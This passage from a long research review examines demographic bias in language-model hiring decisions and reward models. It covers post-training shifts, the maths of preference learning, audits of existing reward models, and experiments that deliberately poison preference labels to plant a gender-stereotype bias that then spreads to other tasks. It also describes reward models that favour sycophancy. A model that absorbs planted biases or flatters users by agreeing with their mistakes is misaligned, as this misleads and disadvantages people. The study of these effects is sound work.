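Wang and colleagues compared these results with a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to employers in several countries. Employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer and women 4% more. The post-trained models, averaged in a similar way, gave Black candidates 9% more, disabled candidates 6% fewer and women 13% more.

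The direction of the racial difference is fairly certain, but its size depends on the benchmark. In a large experiment with Fortune 500 firms by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), Black applicants received only about 9% fewer responses than white applicants. The models also had to choose exactly one applicant, whereas an employer can call back both or neither, and a forced choice can turn a trivial preference into a rejection.

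### Why disabled candidates fared worse

Post-training raised the β for women and Black candidates but lowered it for disabled candidates. To explain this, Wang and colleagues looked at the example answers used to train Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. They used an AI judge to classify 110,295 examples about safety. Similar shares of these mentioned gender (5.8%), race (5.1%) and disability (4.6%). But examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race.

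The researchers also measured how stating each trait moved the model's internal numbers towards or away from choosing that candidate. In the final layer of the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training shifted this effect towards choosing women and Black candidates and slightly away from choosing disabled candidates.

The explanation is plausible but is based on three groups in one family of models. Safety examples also made up only about 5% of the example answers, and the researchers did not analyse the preference labels. They could test the explanation by adding examples about disability, repeating the training and checking whether the penalty shrinks.

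### A change in preference or a better grasp of the task?

The increases of 396% and 413% look large because the starting values were close to zero. Women's share of wins rose by 2.5 percentage points and Black candidates' share by about 1.9.

Post-training also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. The base models' choices were close to random, and the regression explained essentially none of the variation in them. Its fit for the post-trained models was 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

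Random choices can make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model picks at random four times out of five, and otherwise takes the résumés into account and favours women by 53 to 47. Women will then win 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 53% = 50.6% of contests, the same figure as in the base models. If post-training removed the random choices and changed nothing else, β for women would rise about fivefold, and the weights on qualifications would rise by a similar factor.

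A fairer measure is therefore how many years of education it would take to offset a candidate's sex, race or disability. The coefficients reported by Wang and colleagues imply the following:

| Trait | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Worth 1.2 years | Worth 1.3 years |
| Being Black | Worth 0.9 years | Worth 1.0 years |
| Being disabled | Costs 1.6 years | Costs 0.9 years |

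On this measure, post-training barely changed the advantages of women and Black candidates and nearly halved the disability penalty. The results differ somewhat for other qualifications. Relative to grades, for instance, women's advantage grew by 42%. But the base models' preferences are so small that their margins of error are about a third of the estimate for women and nearly half for Black candidates, so even an increase of that size could be due to chance.

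The larger effects are still harmful, because employers use post-trained models and a disabled applicant loses more contests under them whatever the reason. But the reason matters for explaining where the preferences came from. All three preferences ran in the same direction before and after post-training, which suggests that these base models had already learned them from their training text. That fits poorly with the common theory that the text favours white men and post-training then overcorrects.

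### Favouring whoever already does the job

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models favour a group more in occupations where it is already common. Base models did so for women. At average wages and employment, women won 49.9% of contests in the most male-dominated occupations and 51.3% in the most female-dominated ones. The effect is small, but a model would behave this way if it had learned from text who usually does each job.

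After post-training, the corresponding figures were 52.7% and 53.6%, so women had an advantage even in the most male-dominated jobs. The link between this advantage and women's share of the workforce did not change significantly. Women's overall advantage grew about fivefold, and the regression would easily have detected a similar increase in the link. Post-training therefore seems to have added an advantage for women across occupations without adding much preference for candidates who match the existing workforce.

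For race, the link was not statistically significant in either kind of model. For disability, it was in the opposite direction after post-training, with a larger penalty in occupations that employ more disabled people. A model that rewarded resemblance to existing staff would have penalized disabled applicants less in those occupations.

### Smaller shifts and a penalty for age

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten other pairs of base and post-trained models, each from a different developer, and found smaller shifts for race and sex. They used 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each prompt contained a vacancy and two short applicant profiles, each with a job title, a degree and some skills. They gave one of the applicants a name that suggested race and sex, and a graduation year that implied an age below 35 or above 45. They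 repeated each comparison 20 times, listing each applicant first in half of the trials.

On average, post-training raised callback rates by 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants relative to white applicants, and by 1.1 points for women relative to men. A few models account for much of this. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 favoured white names by about seven points, and post-training brought both gaps close to zero. Without those two models, the average shift for race disappears. For sex, post-training raised women's advantage in Nemotron Nano 3 from 3.3 to 9.8 points, and without that model the average shift is half a point.

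In Gemma 3 and Granite 4, post-training removed a preference for white applicants and did not replace it with a noticeable preference for Black applicants. If other developers' base models start out neutral, the same kind of training might make them favor Black applicants, but these results don't show whether it would.

The two studies agree more closely than their headlines suggest. In the post-trained models Bone and colleagues tested, changing a man's name to a woman's raised the callback rate by about 3.1 points. In the ten pairs Wang and colleagues tested, changing the stated sex from male to female would raise an evenly matched candidate's chances by about 3.2 points. The base models differ more, favoring women by 2.0 points in Bone and colleagues' study and 0.6 points in Wang and colleagues'. Bone and colleagues used shorter profiles and software that forced the model to answer with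 one of the two names, and their base models did respond to qualifications. When a base model can do the task reasonably well, more of the preference for women appears before post-training.

The results for age were more consistent. Post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 points on average, and lowered it in eight of the ten models. The largest change was in Granite 4, which went from no gap to a ten-point penalty for older applicants. After post-training, all ten models favoured younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 points.

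The penalty for older applicants may partly reflect an inference that they advanced more slowly. The short profiles gave only one job title, which stayed the same when the graduation year changed. A "senior project engineer" who graduated in 2015 has risen faster than one who graduated in 1995, so a model might treat the younger applicant as more promising. Real employers could make the same inference, and it would still disadvantage older applicants. An experiment with complete career histories could show how much of the penalty depends on this inference.

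### Applicants whom nine out of ten models reject

An applicant whom one model underrates might do better with an employer that uses a different model. Bone and colleagues therefore measured the share of applicants who lost more than half of their trials with at least nine of the ten models. That share rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

For comparison, if ten models each rejected applicants independently with a probability of one half, at least nine would reject the same applicant about 1% of the time. If all ten always agreed, they would all reject about half of the applicants, because each applicant competes against one rival of similar quality on average. The post-trained models were between these extremes.

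Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. The average correlation between two models' decisions, after removing the effects of race, sex and age, rose by 0.38. The correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. But the shared penalty for age affected who was rejected. Among older applicants, 20.1% were rejected by nine or more post-trained models, compared with 14.5% of younger applicants.

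Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, the rate of rejection by almost every model ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with post-trained models. The gap between the lowest and highest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from nearly three to less than two because the rate rose in every group.

These figures probably can't predict how many people would be shut out of work. All ten models compared an applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy, whereas a real applicant would face different rivals at each employer. The rates also depend heavily on the format. When the researchers instead asked for a rating from 1 to 10, between 47% and 55% of applicants in each group met the definition with post-trained models, and fewer than 1% did with base models. Only the pattern by age was similar in both formats.

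### Preference labels are only one part of post-training

Neither set of ten pairs can isolate the effect of preference labels, because comparing the first and last versions measures the combined effect of all the post-training steps. Developers usually begin with example answers, then use preference labels, and often finish with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the answer.

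Ai2 also publishes the versions of Olmo in between, and Bone and colleagues ran their hiring test on these. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used a smaller Olmo 3 model to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, with prompts that didn't state the worker's sex. The table gives the gaps in callback rates in percentage points, and the odds that the worker in a story was a woman, relative to the base model.

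| Olmo after | Women's gap | Black applicants' gap | Older applicants' gap | Odds of a woman in a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | +2.6 | +2.0 | −5.1 | 1 |
| Example answers | +2.6 | −0.4 | −10.1 | 2.31 |
| Preference labels | +2.3 | −0.2 | −9.4 | 2.77 |
| Reinforcement learning | +2.4 | −0.1 | −9.3 | 3.14 |

When Ai2 trained the model on example answers, the age penalty in the hiring test doubled and the advantage for Black applicants disappeared. Training on preference labels changed almost nothing. It may have slightly increased the share of women in the stories, but the margins of error for the odds ratios before and after, 2.31 and 2.77, overlap so much that the difference could be chance. If a base model made half of its workers women, these odds ratios would raise the share to 70% after the example answers, 73% after the preference labels and 76% at the end of post-training.

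Women's advantage in hiring stayed about the same while women became much more common in the stories. The gender a model gives workers in stories is therefore a poor guide to which candidates it would select. Why the stories changed is unclear. Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7% more female than male words in the example answers, and most mentions of the selected occupations referred to men.

Results from the older OLMo model are a stronger hint that preference labels matter. Thaler and colleagues found that it wrote about women more often after preference learning than after training on example answers alone. Its preference data contained more male than female words, but the imbalance was smaller in the preferred responses (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). The model could have learned to mention women more by learning to produce the preferred kind of response. The researchers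 didn't test this by retraining it on balanced labels.

These results come from one developer's models, so they don't establish what preference labels do elsewhere. Other companies use different labels and may rely on them more heavily. Even in Olmo, training on example answers had already changed the model before training on preference labels began. To isolate the labels' effect, researchers would need to train several copies of the same model and vary only the preference labels.

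## Experiments that plant bias in preference labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of preference labels by adding a known bias to a set of them and training otherwise identical models on the original and altered versions. In September 2026, Gaebler and colleagues used this method in *From Constitutions to Control* to give language models a preference for recommending stereotyped jobs. The admissions experiment had used a similar method with officers' scores.

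Like a decision label, a preference label records somebody's judgment. It also covers both responses in a pair, whereas performance ratings are missing for rejected applicants. Bias reversal therefore has no obvious way to occur, and a model trained on prejudiced preference labels should copy the prejudice. The training affects how strongly it does so.

### From labels to a reward

Suppose a user asks a model whether a friend called Sarah should apply to be a dental hygienist or an electrician. Response A recommends the first job and response B the second. Judges read both and pick the better one. Developers usually train the reward model on the assumption that

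chance of preferring A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the score the reward model gives a response. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) turns it into 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), the same curve that converts a hiring model's total into a score between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding five points to every response would change nothing.

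Training adjusts the scores until the formula's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If 60% of judges pick A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A 50–50 split gives a gap of zero, and a 90–10 split gives a gap of about 2.2.

A model answers many kinds of question, so the reward gaps have to be averaged across them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a behaviour favoured by a majority of labels doesn't necessarily have a higher average reward. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference learning.) Suppose judges compare stereotyped and unstereotyped responses to ten equally common kinds of question. In nine of them, 60% of judges prefer the stereotyped response, which gives a gap of 0.41. In the tenth, the stereotype is offensive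 and 99% reject it, which gives a gap of −4.6. Judges then prefer the stereotyped response 54% of the time overall, but the average gap is (9 × 0.41 − 4.6)/10, or about −0.09. Mild training on this reward would make stereotyped responses slightly rarer on average.

### How training can enlarge a small leaning

Developers next train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, since a model that chases reward alone may learn to write nonsense that the reward model happens to like. The training therefore aims for the highest value of

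average reward − w × (distance from the starting model)

where w is the penalty weight. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

With two possible responses, the best solution is easy to find. Let p be the new chance of giving the stereotyped response and p₀ the old one. Raising p slightly gains reward in proportion to the gap, and costs a penalty in proportion to w × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))]. At the optimum the gain equals the cost, which gives

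new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ w)

If the starting model is undecided, its old odds are 1. With judges who choose the stereotyped response 60% of the time and a penalty weight of 1, the new odds are 1.5, so the trained model gives that response 60% of the time, the same rate as the judges. With a weight of 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large and the new odds are 1.5^10, or about 58. The model then gives the stereotyped response 98% of the time, although the judges chose the other one 40% of the time.

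| Stereotyped responses before training | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

The starting model matters as much as the judges do. At a penalty weight of 1, a model that began with 80% stereotyped responses ends up well above the judges' 60%, because the penalty preserves its original bias. The same formula implies that if judges slightly preferred responses that favoured women, training could produce a large advantage for women, though nobody has shown that this is why current models favour them.

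In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme outcome "preference collapse", in which the model virtually ignores the minority's preference. With no penalty, the ideal model gives the majority's response every time, even when judges split 51–49.

These percentages assume that the reward model has learned the judges' preferences perfectly and that training continues until no improvement is possible. In practice, developers work with limited data and often stop early. Xiao and colleagues add that a real reward model's scores may be on the wrong scale. If the gaps between scores are too small, a penalty weight below 1 partly corrects them, and the amplification may be minor. The 98% figure shows that a small leaning among judges can become a large one in a model, but it is a poor forecast for any particular model.

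There is better evidence that the direction of the gap predicts the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. For each question, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others.

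### A planted preference for stereotyped jobs

Gaebler and colleagues started with 200 hiring cases. Each described a person and two jobs, one in an occupation where at least 90% of US workers are women and one where at most 10% are. They made two versions of each case, one with a female first name and pronouns and one with male ones, and prepared two responses to each version, one recommending each job. They counted a response as stereotyped if it recommended the job held mostly by US workers of the same sex as the person described.

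The researchers used three post-trained language models: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each model produced its own preference labels by reading Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, and choosing the response that better fit the constitution.

Before the researchers altered anything, between 52% and 58% of these labels favoured the stereotyped response, depending on the model. A judge that ignored the name would pick the same job for both versions of a case, so exactly half of its choices would be stereotyped. The excess implies that the share of cases in which the name tipped the choice towards the stereotype was 4 to 16 percentage points higher than the share in which it tipped the choice away.

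The researchers then reversed each label that went against the stereotype with probability q, which they raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If 55% of the labels matched the stereotype at first, 73% would match it at q = 0.4 and all of them would at q = 1. They further trained five public reward models on the altered labels, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

Each reward model scored both responses to 2,000 new prompts, made by writing another 1,000 cases once with each name. The researchers then trained the language model to imitate the higher-scoring response to each prompt. Since they held the prompts, the candidate responses and the training procedure fixed, any systematic difference between the resulting models came from the reward.

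Gaebler and colleagues tested the trained models on 200 further cases. As q rose, the share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially in GPT-OSS, and the results for Gemma and Qwen were similar. They plot the shares without listing them, but conclude that the ordinary reward models "largely replicate" the bias in the labels. This is direct evidence that biased preference labels can bias a language model's job recommendations.

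The selection step itself could have increased the bias. The researchers kept the response with the higher reward, however small the difference, so this step had no equivalent of the penalty weight. With a reward model that used only the name and the job, the stereotyped response would be selected every time, even if only 55% of the labels had favoured it. The real reward models could also use the description of the person, which would sometimes outweigh the name.

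### From jobs to films

The bias also spread to a task that the altered labels did not cover. Gaebler and colleagues built 100 pairs of films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Each pair had one film that men had rated relatively higher and one that women had. The researchers asked the trained models which of the two to suggest to a friend with a given name. The more biased the job labels had been, the more often the models matched the film to the friend's apparent sex.

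We can learn little about discrimination from the film result alone. The pairs reflect what men and women really liked, so a model that guesses a stranger's taste from a first name may be making a fair forecast. But the result suggests that the models learned more than a link between certain names and certain jobs. They may have learned to give more weight to a person's sex in general.

If so, checking only the employment labels would not protect an employer. Judges who reward stereotyped gift ideas or holiday tips could affect how the same model assesses applicants. This is a guess, because the experiment tested whether bias spread from jobs to films, not from films to jobs.

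### Rewards built from a rubric

An ordinary reward model reads a whole response and produces one number, so it can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, including a match between names and jobs. Gaebler and colleagues compared this with a rubric-based reward. They had an AI model turn Claude's constitution into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty. A language model scores each response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The preference labels only determine the weights. The experiments used 89 of the criteria, mostly those on which responses differed enough to be informative.

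With this reward, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little as q rose, for both jobs and films, because of how the rubric handles discrimination. An AI grader removes the signs of a person's group from the prompt and gets a new answer to the edited version. It then scores, from 0 to 4, how much the original response differs from that answer. The score measures how much the treatment differs but not whom the difference favours.

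Suppose the fresh answer, given without a name, recommends the electrician's job. Recommending electrician then scores 0 and recommending hygienist scores 3, whichever name is given. The stereotyped response is electrician for Michael and hygienist for Sarah, so labels that always favour the stereotype reward the lower score for Michael and the higher score for Sarah. The two cases push the criterion's weight in opposite directions and cancel out. A reward fitted to these labels may stop penalising different treatment, but this criterion can't make it favour stereotypes.

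The reward could still have learned the preference through other criteria that correlate with stereotyped answers. To prevent this, the researchers also fitted a version in which good behaviour could never lose points and bad behaviour could never gain them. It performed about the same as the unrestricted version, so the choice of criteria seems to have provided most of the protection. In the admissions experiment, the expert criteria gave no protection against a bias about one of the criteria, and a rubric would presumably have the same weakness.

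The comparison makes the rubric look somewhat better than it is. The researchers fitted its weights to 200 altered pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks, but gave the ordinary reward models extra training on 400 altered pairs alone. The rubric may also have barely measured how well a job suited a person, and a reward that can't assess that match can't learn a bias about it. The trained models largely kept their general knowledge and ability to follow instructions, but Gaebler and colleagues report no measure of whether the recommended jobs suited the people described.

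A clearer advantage is that developers can read the weights. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the reward fitted to Gemma's unaltered labels gave points for sycophancy, even though the constitution Gemma was applying discourages it. The researchers could see the mistake in the weights and reverse it. With an ordinary reward model, they would have needed to suspect the problem and test for it.

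### How the experiment differs from ordinary post-training

The experiments used a very large dose of planted bias. All 400 pairs in the reward models' extra training were about jobs, as were 2,000 of the 2,210 examples in the language models' final training. A developer's preference data covers many subjects, from recipes to computer code, so bias in the few labels about employment might have less effect. On the other hand, the bias's spread to films suggests that stereotyped labels on many subjects might reinforce one another.

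The labels also came from AI judges, and the researchers chose the direction of the bias. Human judges might lean towards stereotypes in some occupations and against them in others, or might react more to the tone of a response than to the job it recommends. The experiment shows how biased labels affect a model, but it can't measure the bias in labels that are actually in use.

The researchers selected once from a fixed set of responses rather than using reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps producing new responses and learns from their rewards. Reinforcement learning might transmit less of the bias with a strong penalty and more with a weak one. Gaebler and colleagues say that how rubric-based rewards behave under such training remains an open question. They also ran each setting only once, so small differences between settings could be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to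 explain a pattern that appeared in all three language models.

Finally, the models advised a person on which job to choose, whereas a screener chooses between people for one job. A model that steers women away from electrical work might well mark down women who apply for it, but that would need a separate test.

### Real human preferences and video generators

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced real human preferences through to a finished model. They studied generators that make short videos from written descriptions. Developers often train these generators with reward models that score single images, and the reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of images.

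The researchers began with two public collections of such choices, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. They kept comparisons that showed someone doing one of 42 everyday actions, such as baking or climbing, and in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, people preferred the images of men for 18 of the 26 actions with enough data. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred the images of women for 11 of 18. Both leanings are modest. If each action were equally likely to favor men or women, a result at least as lopsided in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time for HPDv2 and 24% of the time for Pick-a-Pic.

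To measure the reward models, Cai and colleagues generated images of men and women of seven ethnicities doing each action, then used the models to score the images against captions that described the subject only as a "person". They then trained copies of one video generator with different reward models and counted the men and women in the resulting videos. The prompts gave the person's ethnicity but not their sex. Three AI models classified the people in the videos, and their labels for sex closely matched those of human annotators.

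The table gives each reward model's leaning as the average score for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations. The last two rows come from a further experiment with planted labels, in which either the image of the man or the image of the woman always won.

| Reward model | Source of its labels | Leaning towards men | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | HPDv2 | +0.60 | 96% |
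| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Unreleased data | −0.10 | 61% |
| Planted, men preferred | Altered labels | +1.53 | 98% |
| Planted, women preferred | Altered labels | −0.74 | 65% |

In every row, the generator shifted in the direction its reward model leaned. The two planted rows are the strongest evidence, because their reward models were trained the same way on opposite labels, and the resulting generators differed by 33 percentage points.

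The sizes of these effects are harder to explain. HPSv2.1 favoured women by a tenth of a standard deviation, yet it shifted the generator more than the reward model with planted bias, which leaned seven times as far. A reward model's average leaning is evidently a poor guide to the size of its effect. The highest-scoring images may matter more than the average ones, or the reward models may have changed the videos in ways that had little to do with sex.

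It is also uncertain how much the human labels contributed. All three public reward models started from CLIP, a program that scores how well an image fits a caption, and CLIP already leaned towards women by 0.07. Training on Pick-a-Pic moved that figure by just 0.04, so the large drop in the share of men under PickScore may owe more to CLIP than to the human labels. Training a generator with CLIP itself as the reward would help to separate the two effects. The evidence that labels mattered is stronger for HPDv2, whose labels leaned towards men and moved the reward model from −0.07 to +0.60.

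When developers combine several rewards, the leaning of one doesn't determine the result. T2V-Turbo-V1, an already released video generator, was built from a model that showed men in 88% of videos, and was trained with HPSv2.1 and two other sources of reward. The share of men rose to 92%, although HPSv2.1's leaning would be expected to lower it.

Reward training probably changed the ethnic mix of the people shown less than the paper suggests. Cai and colleagues report that some reward models greatly reduced the over-representation of white people when the prompt said only "a person". But their scores seem to compare each group's share with an equal split among the groups that appeared, and the number of groups varied between models. If so, white people made up about 89% of those shown before the reward training and between 87% and 93% afterwards.

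This is only indirect evidence about language models and hiring. The people who supplied the labels were choosing between pictures, not judging anyone's fitness for a job, and may have cared about lighting or a badly drawn hand. The training method also differed, because it adjusted the generator directly to raise its images' scores. The Olmo models' stories about workers suggest that whom a model depicts may have little to do with whom it would hire.

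## What existing reward models prefer

Experiments with planted labels show what a reward model can learn, but not what the reward models in use have learned. Researchers can test the models in use without seeing their preference labels, because a reward model will score any response. Most of the models tested so far lean towards stereotypes about men, women and occupations. It is less clear whether they favour responses that give each job to the sex that usually holds it, or how much of any leaning comes from preference labels. The largest developers rarely publish their reward models, so most of the evidence concerns models from smaller companies, research institutes and open-source developers.

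### Stereotypes as paired comparisons

In the broadest study, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and the other 11 were language models that had been trained directly on preference labels and can also score responses. The researchers closely examined five of the dedicated models, all of which rank highly on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that checks how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

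The researchers built 2,123 pairs from StereoSet, a public collection of stereotypes. One item begins "My professor is a Hispanic man." The stereotyped continuation is that he came to the country illegally, and the alternative is that he is a legal citizen. The researchers presented the opening as a user's message and the continuations as possible responses, then recorded which scored higher. Their results imply that the stereotyped response scored higher in the following shares of pairs.

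| Reward model | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 64% | 58% | 43% | 40% | 51% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 67% | 61% | 46% | 46% | 54% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 63% | 61% | 44% | 44% | 53% |
| InternLM2 7B | 52% | 48% | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Eurus 7B | 64% | 60% | 50% | 42% | 55% |

Four of the five models clearly preferred stereotypes about gender and profession, and four clearly preferred the alternative to the stereotype for race. There were only 78 pairs about religion, so InternLM2's is the only religion result unlikely to be due to chance.

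The average in the last column hides most of this. Skywork's average is a near-neutral 51% only because its preference for stereotypes about gender and profession cancels its preference against those about race and religion. A developer who checked only the average would conclude there was nothing to fix.

The gender and profession results hold beyond these five models. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred stereotypes about professions, while none significantly preferred the opposite in either category. For race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the alternative.

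These results don't yet show that reward models match people to jobs traditionally held by their sex, because StereoSet's profession pairs mostly concern what people in a job are supposedly like, not whether men or women do it.

### Pronouns in 60 occupations

A second test, closer to hiring, used WinoGender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations in which only a pronoun changes, as in "The technician told the customer that she could pay with cash." Ghazaryan and Dönmez used the part of each sentence before the pronoun as the user's message and the rest as the response, which gave them 240 pairs comparing "she" with "he". The pronoun referred to the worker in half of the pairs and to someone else, such as the customer, in the other half.

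The five models differed in their gender preferences. Skywork scored the male version higher in 73% of the pairs, while Eurus scored the female version higher in 65% and InternLM2 did so in 60%. ArmoRM and INF-ORM had no clear preference. Of all 16 dedicated models, six leaned towards male pronouns, four leaned towards female pronouns and six leaned towards neither.

For the pairs about the worker, the researchers also calculated how evenly each model's preferences split across occupations. Skywork preferred "he" in about 46 of the 60 occupations. The split was about 39 to 21 for InternLM2, 36 to 24 for Eurus, 32 to 28 for INF-ORM and 31 to 29 for ArmoRM.

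A model that ignored the occupation and picked pronouns at random would produce an even split, but so might one that preferred "she" for every job done mostly by women and "he" for every job done mostly by men. INF-ORM's scores favoured male pronouns by 0.11 points on average, but the average gap regardless of direction was 0.29. So it favoured male pronouns for some jobs and female pronouns for others, as it would if it matched pronouns to the workforce. But with only two pairs per occupation, chance could also produce this pattern. Ghazaryan and Dönmez don't list the results by occupation or compare them with women's share of each job. Correlating the two would be a simple way to tell which explanation is right.

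In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that score images, using sets of images that differed mainly in the apparent race or sex of the person shown. When they paired the images with captions naming an occupation, the scores correlated with women's share of US employment in that occupation. This is the most direct evidence that reward models favour people who match the existing workforce.

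They also adjusted generated images step by step to raise their scores, using captions that didn't mention race or sex. When the scores came from a reward model called ImageReward, classification software labelled more than 39% of the images of women as images of men after the adjustment, and more than 80% of the images of Black people as images of white people.

The image results may not carry over to text. They also may not come from preference labels, because one of the models tested, CLIP, didn't learn from people's preferences. Gadhia and colleagues found that their finished language model, Olmo, departs from the workforce in the other direction. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, women made up a larger share of the workers in its stories than of the actual workforce.

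### When tests of the same bias disagree

ArmoRM had almost no preference between pronouns but the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that three of the six dedicated models with no clear leaning on the pronoun test significantly preferred stereotypes on the stereotype test. The size of a model's bias on one test poorly predicted its size on the other, with a correlation of 0.38 that could be due to chance.

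The pronoun test is sensitive to small changes in setup. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of the models' choices and lowered Skywork's preference for male pronouns from 73% to 61%. Even rescoring identical text in batches of a different size changed 2% to 20% of the choices, because some models' scores for "he" and "she" were nearly equal. The StereoSet results were more stable. A similar instruction changed 13% to 23% of choices, but the clear leanings on gender, profession and race kept their direction.

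A reward model can also avoid stereotyped answers by preferring irrelevant ones, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared each stereotyped continuation with an irrelevant one, such as a sentence about a bruised knee. Four of the five models preferred the relevant sentence in 87–95% of pairs, whether or not it was stereotyped. InternLM2, which looked best on the stereotype test, preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56%. Another model, OffsetBias, did so in 69%, although its developers had trained it on data designed to remove bias. A language model trained with such rewards might become less stereotyped mainly by going off topic. The test's unusual format may be partly responsible, since InternLM2 preferred the relevant sentence once the researchers told it to continue the text.

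Choosing the highest-ranked reward model on RewardBench gives a developer little protection against gender stereotypes. Across the 24 models with published scores, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on safety and morality questions. Its correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion, but −0.37 for gender, which could be due to chance. Among the dedicated reward models alone, the gender correlation was 0.18.

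### Group names, dialects and academic fields

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for bias without using job stereotypes. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, they had each of ten reward models score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary (roughly 128,000 or 256,000 entries, depending on the model) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's lowest-scoring answers included "blacks" alongside "killers" and "massacres", and another's included "homosexuals".

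No group of people is an obvious answer to that question, so the researchers compared the models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where about 12,500 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 203rd of roughly 7,500 items in the human ranking, but 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. The site's visitors weren't a representative sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 6,000 places.

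Christian and colleagues suspect that training reward models to avoid harm may teach them to mark down the names of minority groups, if those names often appear in offensive responses that labellers reject. One model's results support this explanation, because the word "Jews" appeared in some of its lowest-scoring answers about both the greatest thing ever and the worst. A model that had learned hostility towards Jews should have scored the word highly in answer to the second question. Although the study didn't test this, a penalty for mentioning a group could still matter in hiring, for instance if a summary of a résumé lost points for including an award from a Black professional association.

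Dialect is another sign of group membership. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used software to translate 1,843 RewardBench items, each with a better and a worse response, from mainstream English. The models' accuracy at picking the better response fell by an average of four percentage points after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 also gave the translated responses lower scores than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The models preferred replies in mainstream English even when the user's message was in African American Language.

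The translations may have exaggerated the bias. Speakers of the dialect had rated one translation tool's output about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have penalized awkward writing. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written or spoken by people, six models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American Language and two had no clear preference. Those texts were mostly social media posts, scored without a user's message, so they differed from what reward models normally score. A fair test would need ordinary questions and answers written by speakers of the dialect.

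To measure fairness between social groups, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, used eight academic fields as the groups, including physics, economics and computer science. They collected the titles and abstracts of 2,000 papers in each field. Eight reward models then scored each abstract as a response to a request to write one for that title. Every model's average score differed significantly between fields, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed in each model.

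This is probably weak evidence of how a language model trained on these rewards would treat anyone. Adding a point to the reward for every response to a physicist's request would raise the average for physics but wouldn't change the gaps between responses to the same request, so training would produce the same language model. The study also assumes that abstracts from all fields are equally good, which would be hard to check.

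### Labels or base model?

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model can keep leanings that the language model already had. A stereotyped reward model therefore does not prove that its labels were stereotyped.

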